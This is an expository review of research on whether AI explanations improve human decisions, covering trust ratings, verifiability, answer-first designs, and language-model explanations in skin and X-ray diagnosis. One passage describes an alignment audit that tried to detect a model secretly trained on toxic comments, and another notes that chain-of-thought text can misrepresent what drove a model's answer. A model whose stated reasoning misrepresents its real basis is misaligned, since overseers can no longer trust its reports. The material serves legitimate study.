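Before testing an explanation on people, a researcher can ask how much it could possibly help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines three quantities for this, all measured in units of decision quality, such as accuracy.

The *theoretic value* is the difference between the best performance possible with all the information about a case and the best possible without any of it. If 70% of orders in the queue are honest, approving every order gives 70% accuracy. If a perfect reasoner who read every detail would reach 90%, the theoretic value is 20 percentage points.

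The *human-complementary value* is the part of this that people's decisions don't already capture. Suppose a perfect reasoner who knew only the analysts' decisions could reach 85%. That would leave five points for an explanation to help with.

The *behavioral value* of an explanation is the average difference in decision quality between people who see the explanation and people who see only the score, preferably with people assigned to the two groups at random.

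Guo, Ustun and Hullman also prove that an explanation computed from the case details and the prediction has no value to a perfect reasoner who already has both. A real analyst may still benefit, because she can't take in everything on the screen or work out what it implies. The proof doesn't cover a source document that adds a fact from outside the case file.

A reanalysis of two earlier experiments shows why people's accuracy without help matters. In the hotel-review task, people were poor at spotting fake reviews, which left a lot of room for improvement. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting ten random words raised it by 7.

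Random highlights carry no information about whether a review is fake, yet Lai and Tan found that people accepted the model's advice more often with random highlights than with none. Since the model was much more accurate than the participants, anything that made them follow it more would have raised their accuracy. Much of the gain from the real highlights may also have come from people following the model more often. A positive behavioral value therefore does not show that people learned to recognise the model's mistakes.

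In the other experiment, also by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. The explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what the participants' own decisions already reflected. The explanations' behavioral value was between 0 and 1 point for books and between −2 and 0 points for beers. Guo, Ustun and Hullman say their method would have predicted this failure, and suggest first running a small pilot without explanations to see what people miss.

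They also applied the method to an alignment audit, a check for hidden problems in how an AI model was trained. They trained two language models, one on toxic comments and one on harmless ones. The auditor saw a text from one of the models and had to say whether that model had been trained on toxic comments. The explanations described features, patterns inside the model that were found with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. Three features contained nearly all the information the auditor needed, and a fourth and fifth added almost nothing. But the auditor's accuracy rose by only 2 points with three features and 4 points with five, so the auditor did not use most of the available information.

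The auditor in this demonstration was another language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for a person. The result shows how to find the gap between what an explanation contains and what its reader gets from it, but human auditors might use the features better or worse than Qwen3-14B did.

### When trust and behaviour come apart

Many studies of explanations measure only ratings. Truss and colleagues, for example, tested hypotheses only about perceived understanding and perceived trust, and found that explanations written by a language model increased both. Studies that measure ratings and behaviour together show that inferring one from the other is risky.

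In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues showed people 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Its explanation was either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. When it mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, the similar meals were plates of fries, so an attentive participant could see the mistake.

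One group of 183 people predicted the AI's answers, a proxy task called forward simulation. In a separate group that made the decisions themselves, 65 people saw explanations, 19 saw only the AI's advice and 18 had no AI.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the proxy task (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust in the real task (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Accuracy in the real task when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
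| Accuracy in the real task when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

In the proxy task, people trusted the AI more when it showed similar meals than when it listed ingredients, but they predicted its answer correctly 64% of the time with either explanation. In the real task, people instead trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, but they caught more of its mistakes when it showed similar meals. They followed right advice more often than wrong advice by 41 points with the similar meals and 29 points with the ingredients.

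Buçinca and colleagues suggest that checking a list of ingredients takes effort, and that people skip it when they can answer without it. The proxy task required them to check it. The researchers then had 11 people do the real task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. Having to talk may have made them study the explanations more closely, so watching people use a screen can change how they use it.

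The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. The evidence that explanations helped overall is weaker. Accuracy was 74% with explanations and 68% with advice alone. But the statistical test treated about 2,000 answers as independent when they came from 84 people, which probably made the result look more certain than it was. People would also have done slightly better, at 75%, by always following the AI.

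Trust can also fall without a change in behaviour. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested PaperTrail, a screen that splits a language model's answer into separate claims, matches each one to evidence in scientific papers, and marks unsupported claims. They asked 26 NASA researchers to improve drafts that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. Each researcher used PaperTrail for one draft and a screen with ordinary source links for the other.

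Average trust in the language model was 4.22 out of 7 with the source links and 3.68 with PaperTrail, a statistically significant difference. Reliance was 0.73 with the links and 0.75 with PaperTrail, which is no significant change. Martin-Boyle and colleagues defined reliance as

1 − (word edits needed to turn the draft into the final text) / (number of words in the longer text)

They ignored minor words such as "the". A score of 1 means that the participant changed nothing.

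People who trusted the model more also edited less when they had the ordinary links (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail the correlation was only 0.06. Participants had about 20 minutes for each draft, the system was slow, and they rated PaperTrail as harder to use. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Many participants seem to have become more doubtful without having time to act on their doubts.

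The edit score has a serious limitation as a measure of reliance because it does not account for whether the text was correct. Someone who carefully checks a true sentence and leaves it alone gets the same score as someone who never reads it. The score could have stayed the same even if PaperTrail led people to correct more false claims and leave more true ones alone. With only 26 participants, the study could also have missed a modest change.

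Ratings of explainability and trustworthiness can differ even for the same system. Researchers often study clinicians' trust with vignettes, short written scenarios about an imagined AI system. *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions Among Medical Students* divided 68 clinicians among three such scenarios. They rated the system in a triage scenario as less explainable, on average, than the other two (3.92 against 4.47 and 4.54), but their ratings of trustworthiness did not differ significantly. The study was large enough to detect only big differences, so a smaller effect on trust remains possible. Participants in a vignette study also don't have to decide whether to follow advice that might be wrong.

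### The case for still measuring trust

Trust ratings are modestly related to behaviour. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study of 223 dermatologists in which self-reported trust accounted for up to 24% of the variation in reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust scale accounted for about 7% of the variation in how often people used the AI's explanation to decide. Neither figure shows whether people relied on the AI at the right times.

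Trust may matter more for adoption, or whether people use a tool at all. In most experiments, the advice appears on the screen whether participants want it or not. At work, an analyst who thinks the model is useless may stop reading the panel, and then even an excellent explanation can't help her. Buçinca and colleagues criticize trust ratings but accept that they may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI and follow its advice. They recommend using the ratings alongside measures of performance.

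Questions that compare a tool with its alternatives probably predict adoption best. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) asked people how comfortable they would be relying on a language model rather than a web search for various health tasks. People who had read specific warnings about the model's risks were generally less comfortable than people who had seen only a generic disclaimer. They might go back to searching the web, which would reduce overreliance on the model but also lose its good advice. A merchant could similarly ask analysts whether they would rather work with or without the explanation panel, and get an answer long before the first disputed charges arrive.

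## When explanations help people catch errors

When a model makes a recommendation about a camera order, an analyst can catch a mistake only by checking the recommendation. She could work through the order herself, but then the model saves her no effort. If checking takes too long, she may just accept the recommendation. An explanation might help by giving her a quicker way to check.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve individual decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the model's answer. Improvement here means complementary performance, where a person and a model together do better than either would alone.

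### Answers that are easy to check

In Fok and Weld's main example, a model predicts that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either solve the maze or trust the answer. If the model also outputs the path, the person can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall. NP-complete problems are similar in that nobody knows a fast general method for solving them, but a proposed solution can be checked quickly.

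When answers are this easy to check, even a bad model is useful. Suppose a program sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. If the explanations let both of them see at once whether the program is right, they can accept its correct answers and do the other photographs themselves. Avery's accuracy becomes

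0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

and Blake's becomes 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.55. Both do slightly better than before, with help from a program that is nearly always wrong.

An explanation can help a person check an answer even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached that answer. A model that solves a maze may have found the exit by a method unrelated to the route it draws, but if the route is open, the answer is right. A complete list of a large model's weights describes the model exactly but gives a person no practical way to check an answer.

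The same type of explanation can let people check a model's answer in one task but not in another. Fok and Weld compare two cases in which a model highlights text. In the first, the model is asked where Albert Einstein was born. It answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, so a reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. In the second, the model is asked whether a film review is positive. It answers "yes" and highlights praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. A reader can find that out only by reading the whole review, which was the original task.

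Feature attributions usually resemble the film example. Occasionally one exposes an obvious fault, such as a lung-cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom improves decisions. First, models often make mistakes for plausible reasons, so the explanation looks normal. Second, a strange explanation may accompany a correct answer, so a person who notices something strange still has to work out the answer from scratch.

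To support their argument, Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five, and all five showed complementary performance, meaning the person and model together did better than either alone. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no complementary performance. The remaining three did, but people had also achieved it with just the model's predictions and confidence scores. The pattern is very neat, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the results were public. The five successes also came from mazes and question-answering, where answers are unusually easy to check.

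Some predictions can't be verified when the decision is made. No explanation can prove that a defendant will commit another crime, because that depends on future events. But a phone call might settle whether the cardholder placed the camera order. An explanation that directs the analyst to a fact she can look up, such as a mistyped postcode, is therefore more likely to help than one that only ranks the inputs.

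### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran experiments on a similar idea for *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They proposed that people choose whether to check the AI's output by weighing the effort against the benefit of a right answer. Other researchers had instead blamed overreliance on mental biases that are hard to avoid.

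For example, suppose a model picks the wrong exit from a maze 20% of the time, and a participant earns 50 cents for each right answer. If she always follows the model, she loses an average of 10 cents per maze compared with solving every maze correctly. She would give up 15 cents to avoid the effort of solving a large maze, so she follows the model.

Now the model draws its route, which takes her 4 cents' worth of effort to trace. One time in five, she finds a wall in the way and has to solve the maze herself, which takes another 15 cents' worth. Checking therefore takes 4 + 0.2 × 15 = 7 cents' worth of effort on average, less than the 10 cents for trusting the model, so she checks. If the route is instead a long list of written directions that takes 12 cents' worth of effort to follow, checking takes 15 cents' worth on average, and she goes back to trusting the model. If the maze is small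 and takes only 2 cents' worth of effort to solve, she finds the exit herself with or without an explanation.

The results mostly fit this account. Across five experiments, 731 people recruited online chose among four possible exits from each maze. A simulated AI was right 80% of the time, close to how well people had done alone in pilot tests. In the first experiment, a highlighted route reduced overreliance and raised accuracy in large mazes (50 by 50 squares), but it did not reduce overreliance in small ones (10 by 10), where people could easily find the exit themselves. The researchers had expected a reduction in medium-sized mazes too, but didn't find one.

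The other experiments varied the effort and the reward:

- When the route came as written directions ("left, up, right"), people followed more wrong advice than with highlights. They followed about as much as people who saw no explanation.
- When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody followed wrong advice. Only 15 people saw this version, with three wrong answers each.
- People followed less wrong advice when a right answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent.
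- People put a higher money value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read.

However, the researchers designed the explanations so that every wrong answer came with a route that passed through a wall, and anyone who traced the route was certain to find the mistake. Attribution bars don't guarantee this, because they can look the same whether the score is right or wrong.

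### Explanations that did not help

Many early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in these studies the model alone was more accurate than the people it was helping. On the fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51% of the time and the model 87%.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the model did about equally well. These were the beer reviews, book reviews and law-school questions whose data other researchers later reanalysed. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers and, after screening, had about 100 for each version of each task. The model got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law-school questions right. Workers on the reviews earned an extra bonus for accuracy above 90%, so they could not earn it just by copying the model.

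One group saw the model's prediction and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the law-school questions. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time without the model, 89% with its prediction and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words that had most influenced it. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks, even when a researcher had chosen the highlighted phrases or written the arguments.

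Bansal and colleagues compared people who saw reasons for a model's answer with people who saw only its confidence. When the model was wrong, those who saw reasons did worse on beer reviews and law-school questions but about five points better on book reviews. The researchers suggest that most people could easily spot the model's mistakes about books, and so learned to rely on it less.

The confidence score was hard to improve on because it already warned people about most of the model's mistakes. In each set of 50 reviews, the model made eight mistakes, and seven were among the 25 reviews with the lowest confidence scores. The explanations also did little to help people check the model's answers. As Vasconcelos and colleagues point out, reading a written argument for an answer takes about as much effort as answering the question.

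This experiment used RoBERTa, an early language model. Current models are much better at law-school questions, so the balance the researchers arranged between people and model would be hard to reproduce with the same questions today. But a good argument for a wrong answer may still persuade people, and stronger models write better arguments.

Explanations can also distract people from a mistake. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's full formula, including how much each feature added to the price, while others saw only its prediction. The researchers described the model as using either two features or eight, but chose apartments for which nearly all the predictions were the same in both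 versions, so that only the presentation differed.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. Their guesses were off by $132,000 on average, compared with more than $200,000 in the other groups. But they did not follow the model's predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate.

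The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula, including the $350,000 figure, still stayed closer to this price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers took up attention people needed to notice the strange apartment. Their other two experiments support this. When people estimated the price themselves before seeing the model's prediction, those who saw the formula did no worse than the others. The same was true when people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual, which they needed to know and the formula had not shown.

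The evidence about large mistakes comes from only two unusual apartments. The researchers invented one of them, which had three bathrooms, so it had no true price. But the other was real, and in the first two experiments, people who saw the formula also made bigger errors on it.

### Heat maps for factory inspectors and radiologists

The best evidence for a benefit comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), which tested heat maps on people doing tasks from their own jobs. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers looked at photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective, and approved or rejected each one. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed lesions.

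In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to see the model's score alone or the score with a heat map. Many other studies lack a score-only condition. The pictures came from files, so no customer or patient was affected. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a person's accuracy on the normal pictures and on the abnormal ones.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, heat map | Radiology, score only | Radiology, heat map |
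|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions followed | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |
| Gap between the two rates of following | 79.9 points | 95.5 points | 30.1 points | 32.9 points |

With the heat maps, the factory workers followed more correct predictions and fewer wrong ones. They took no longer, at about five seconds per board. Crowd workers who did the same task also benefited.

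With heat maps, the radiologists followed the model more often whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy rose because the model was usually right and they had been rejecting more than a quarter of its correct predictions. The gap between how often they followed correct predictions and how often they followed wrong ones barely changed, so the heat maps did little to help them tell the two apart. Both groups found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, and the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms.

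The effort needed to check the model's output may explain the difference. A heat map shows a factory worker where to look on a circuit board, and a missing component is usually easy to see. A radiologist who looks at a highlighted patch of lung still has to decide whether a faint shadow is a lesion. In both jobs, a heat map helps more with checking what the model has marked than with finding what it has missed, which requires searching the rest of the image.

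The figures for wrong predictions come from very few pictures. The model's reported accuracy implies that it got five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays wrong, and different mistakes might have been much easier or harder to catch. For medicine more generally, the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) covers 53 studies in which explanations or displays of uncertainty were important, and reports both good and bad effects.

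### Making people think first

If people skip the checking, designers can try to make them do it, an approach called cognitive forcing. The interface may ask people for their own answer before it shows the advice, make them wait a few seconds, or show an explanation only when they ask for it.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs in a 2021 experiment. People followed wrong advice less often than when they saw the advice and explanation immediately. But according to Vasconcelos and colleagues, they also followed correct advice less often, and they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A fraud team that adopted such a design could therefore catch more of the model's mistakes without making more correct decisions overall.

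Asking people to answer first does not guarantee that they read the explanation afterwards. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation, as highlights, a bar chart or text. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%. Always following the AI would have been slightly more accurate, at 73.3%, because it was right about 11 of the 15 students.

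In 44.8% of cases, people made their final decision less than five seconds after the AI's suggestion appeared. To test attention, the researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation telling people to pick the wrong answer. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. But the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where every participant's first answer was right and the AI agreed, so they had little reason to read the explanation.

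People spent only about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. This seems sensible, but it means answer-first designs can miss errors that the person and the AI share. If the analyst and the model both mistake a thief for an honest customer, their agreement gives her no reason to look again. In Spillner and colleagues' study, participants changed an answer that the AI had agreed with in only 0.68% of cases.

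### Contrasts and evidence without a verdict

An explanation may be more useful if it addresses the mistake a person is likely to make. People who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened instead of what they expected, and a contrastive explanation answers that question. It might show the analyst why the model recommends rejecting the camera order rather than approving it as a gift, and leave out details that fit either decision.

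To write a contrastive explanation, a program needs an estimate of what the person expected. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, built a system that recommends exercises. One model chooses the exercise, and another predicts what a typical person would choose. The program finds where the two choices differ, and a language model describes the difference.

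In a test with 628 people, those who saw contrastive explanations became better at making the decisions on their own than those who saw ordinary explanations, and they were no less accurate with the AI's help. Asking people for their own choice first, instead of having the program predict it, made no significant difference to learning or accuracy, but it left people feeling less competent and less in control.

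Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues measured how much people learned over a short period, not whether they caught more of the AI's mistakes. Better skills should make mistakes easier to catch, but the researchers did not test how long the improvement lasts.

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, has proposed going further and removing the recommendation. In his "evaluative AI", the program presents evidence for and against each option and leaves the decision to the person, who has no verdict to copy. This differs from abstention, where a model declines to answer only when it is unsure. For the camera order, the screen might show that the delivery address appears in two earlier disputes and that the same card was used for six years of undisputed orders.

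Fok and Weld suggest why evidence for several options might help. Suppose a model is asked which of a maze's three exits is nearest. A route to the exit it recommends doesn't show whether another is nearer. If the model drew the shortest route to each exit, a person could compare the routes at a glance. Fok and Weld have not tested this prediction.

Bansal and colleagues tested a similar idea but still showed the model's recommendation. Some participants saw evidence for the model's two most likely answers. In a pilot with beer reviews, people who saw this were less likely to follow wrong advice than people who saw evidence for only one answer, but correct advice also helped them less. In the main study, showing evidence for both answers did not significantly change accuracy, and participants found these explanations less useful than the others.

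The researchers also tried showing evidence for the second answer only when the model's confidence was low. People then agreed less with its uncertain predictions, as intended, but they were no more accurate overall, because doubting the model's answer did not help them identify the right one.

Removing the verdict also has drawbacks. When the model is better than the analyst, its recommendation is valuable, and without it she has to weigh the evidence herself, which takes longer. In some versions of evaluative AI, the analyst makes a provisional decision and the system then critiques it, but people generally dislike getting help after they have made up their minds. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues mention a recent interactive version that seems to avoid this problem by letting people revise their ideas as they look at the evidence.

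### Skipped explanations and shifted attention

When explanations are optional, many people don't look at them, and sometimes they have a motive not to. *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes an experiment by Alex Chan, an economist at the school. Participants acting as loan officers decided how to allocate a real $10,000 loan between two unemployed borrowers, one of whom an AI had classified as high-risk. About 80% chose to see the AI's predictions, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation.

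Participants who earned more if the loan was repaid were more likely than others to want the prediction and more likely to avoid the explanation, especially after hearing that it might involve race or gender. In one version that drew attention to fairness checks, they skipped the explanation about 10 percentage points more often than people whose pay did not depend on repayment. When Chan replaced race and gender with arbitrary details, the difference almost vanished. These participants seem to have wanted to avoid learning that the profitable choice might be discriminatory.

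Chan's second experiment removed the question of fairness and found another reason people undervalue explanations. An AI had labelled a loan high-risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether that was why. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent the two years earning a professional certificate.

This should have made the explanation more valuable, because participants could now discount the high-risk label if the gap in employment had caused it, but not if something else had. But the amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan led them through the reasoning. Similarly, a fraud analyst who knows about a gift promotion may not realise that her knowledge is a reason to check why the model scored an order highly.

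People who read an explanation may spend less time looking at the case itself. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 16 hospital staff, mostly ward managers, as they considered an AI's suggestions for changing a shift plan. Each participant judged six suggestions with brief reasons, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without.

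When the suggestions came with reasons, the median share of viewing time that people spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and the share they spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Both changes were statistically significant. But the reasons had no significant effect on decisions. People accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without, and were about equally confident.

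Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons reduced the need to check the plan by eye. But the reasons alone are not enough to judge a suggestion, because the information that could reveal a bad one, such as who else is working that night, is in the plan. The researchers did not measure whether people accepted the right suggestions, so the shift in attention away from the plan could mean more efficient checking or just less checking. Part of the shift was also inevitable, because the reasons added text to read beside the suggestions.

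## Explanations written by language models

The screen for the camera order could show a sentence instead of bars or coloured patches, for example, "This order looks risky because a new customer is sending an expensive camera to an address far from the card's billing address." People can understand a narrative explanation like this without learning to read a chart, and a language model can write one in seconds, but it can write an equally fluent one when the prediction is wrong.

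### Where the text comes from

A developer can have a program calculate an attribution, such as the SHAP values for the order, and pass it to a language model to describe in plain sentences. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, Explingo, in which one language model writes the text and another grades it for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. If the rewording is accurate, the text gives real information about the classifier, but it has all the limits of the attribution. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, people found narratives of this kind more convincing than the SHAP output alone in 93% of cases. Their understanding of the model's reasoning also tended to improve greatly, but this did not affect whether they agreed with the model.

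Alternatively, the developer can give the language model the case details and the classifier's answer, and ask it to justify that answer. The model might write that thieves favour expensive electronics if the classifier labelled the camera order fraudulent, or that people often send presents to other cities if it labelled the same order honest. Both reasons are sensible, but neither is based on how the classifier computed the score of 560.

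A language model can also make a prediction and explain it in the same reply. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that such an explanation describes why the answer is correct, not necessarily why the model gave it. Developers often ask for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. These steps can influence the answer, but *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) cites evidence that the steps can misrepresent what determined it.

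The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes explanations that are faithful to the model from those that are plausible, meaning that people find them coherent and understandable. Training probably favours plausibility, because developers tune language models on people's ratings of their replies. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people preferred longer, more detailed explanations.

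### Skin diagnosis by lay people and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, reports two experiments that compared written reasons with other explanations. In the first, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs of skin marks and decided whether each mark was a melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or an ordinary mole. They also saw an image classifier's predictions, which were right for ten of the 12.

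The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four displays. One showed only the classifier's prediction and confidence. Each of the others added a heat map, similar images, or a written reason from GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can read images. GPT-4V wrote a reason for whatever the classifier had already predicted.

People were right 69.7% of the time on their own and 75.8% with the AI's help. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, differed between displays:

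| | Prediction only | Heat map | Similar images | Written reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the model was right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| When the model was wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |
| All photographs | +4.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.7 |

There were only two possible answers, so anyone who got a photograph wrong when the model was wrong had agreed with the model. Compared with the prediction alone, the written reason therefore raised agreement with right advice by 4.8 points and agreement with wrong advice by 6.5 points. It produced the largest gain overall only because the model was right five times out of six. If people reacted in the same way to a less accurate model, the text would stop helping once the model was right less than about 58% of the time:

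4.8 × p = 6.5 × (1 − p), so p ≈ 0.58

Xu and colleagues measured accuracy and found no statistically significant overall differences between displays. Accuracy also counts a missed melanoma the same as a false alarm.

When the model was right, lay people did better with written reasons than with heat maps or similar images, most noticeably among explanations that three dermatologists had rated as poor quality. When the model was wrong, the written reasons made people's confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. GPT-4V rarely described signs that were not there. More often, it applied a real diagnostic rule to an unclear picture. For example, when a harmless but irregular mole had been classified as a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that one half did not match the other. A reader who looks again may well start to see the asymmetry.

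In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians typed their three most likely diagnoses for each of 12 images of various skin diseases. On their own, they put the right disease first 11.5% of the time. The model was right about 79% of the time, and its help raised their accuracy by 21.5 percentage points. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article about the published version, Zewe reports that the physicians did best with the prediction alone and that text from a language model helped them least. In the preprint, the gains were about 26 points with the prediction alone and 18 with a written reason, but the difference was not statistically significant.

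Wrong predictions changed the physicians' accuracy by no more than about two points with any display, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the model's mistakes. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the physicians were seldom right on their own and so had little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong diagnosis would have got the same score. The physicians ended up right only about 33% of the time, while copying the model would have made them right about 79% of the time, so they rejected much of its good advice.

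The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students and found more "deferential" participants among them, meaning people who were right only on images that the model also got right. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes the students as noticeably more deferential to wrong advice than experienced doctors. But the task is hard, and the definition also covers people who reject every wrong prediction and still can't name the disease.

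Both experiments also varied the order of advice. Some people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's answer first and later reconsidered with it hidden. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy. Participants who saw the AI's answer first tended to be more deferential, by an average of 8.4 points among lay people, but this difference was not statistically significant.

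Among physicians, the largest increase, 19.0 points, came with written reasons. Columbia DBMI reports the same pattern for the published version and says physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw the language model's explanation first. The 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of display and order, about 19 in each, so the 19-point increase amounts to about four people.

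### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

A radiology experiment gave a more favourable result. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short case description and one or two scans. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. The "standard output" gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation, the "differential diagnosis" listed five possible diseases in order of likelihood with a reason for each, and the "chain-of-thought" advice explained one diagnosis step by step.

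Radiologists given the model's step-by-step advice were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those working alone, 7.2 points more often than those given its standard output, and 9.7 points more often than those given a differential diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

The study's own data give little support to its claim about correcting errors. Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time. Those shown the standard output followed wrong diagnoses 25.0% of the time when the accompanying explanation was correct and 30.6% of the time when it was not. The improvement was in following correct diagnoses, which the step-by-step group did more than 90% of the time.

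The step-by-step advice was also more accurate. Asking GPT-4 to reason in steps raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, which is one more correct diagnosis in 20 cases and could account for several of the 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of more accurate advice from the effect of the explanation format. When they adjusted for whether the advice was correct, the step-by-step group still did better than the standard-output group. When they looked only at cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or equally wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the standard output, a difference that was not significant. They point out that this second analysis leaves out the cases where the AI's help made the most difference.

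The standard output also contained more than a score. It averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the step-by-step advice, and the published example includes several reasons for its diagnosis. The comparison is therefore partly between a short explanation and a long one.

The differential diagnosis was the most harmful. Radiologists followed a wrong first suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diseases looks complete, so radiologists stop considering others. Showing several options does not work like evaluative AI if the program ranks them.

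### Expertise, task and checkable steps

The dermatology and radiology results partly agree. Lay people given written reasons and radiologists given step-by-step reasoning both followed correct advice more often, and neither group got better at rejecting wrong advice. However, the text made lay people follow wrong advice more often, an effect not seen in the radiologists.

Expertise is the obvious explanation. The radiologists averaged 13.6 years of medical experience, so they could compare each step with what they already knew. A lay person who reads about an irregular border has nothing to compare it with, so she treats the text as part of her evidence. But expertise doesn't guarantee a benefit, since the primary care physicians gained least from written reasons.

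The explanations also served different purposes. GPT-4V had to justify another model's answer and could not reject it. In the radiology study, GPT-4 produced both the diagnosis and the reasons, and whenever its step-by-step diagnosis was wrong, its explanation was wrong too, so a careful reader had a mistake to find. Radiologists could also compare the steps with a written case history, while lay people had only a photograph.

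It is unclear how much the radiologists used this opportunity. When the step-by-step advice gave the right diagnosis for the wrong reasons, they followed it 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than when the reasons were right. They may have been judging the diagnosis and paying little attention to the argument. In the published example, GPT-4 names the disease before listing its reasons, so "step by step" may describe the layout of the text better than how the model reached the diagnosis.

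The task matters too. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 100 university students visual puzzles in which they chose the missing picture in a grid of shapes. They gave another 80 students logic questions from the law-school admission test. The AI was right about six of the ten items in each set.

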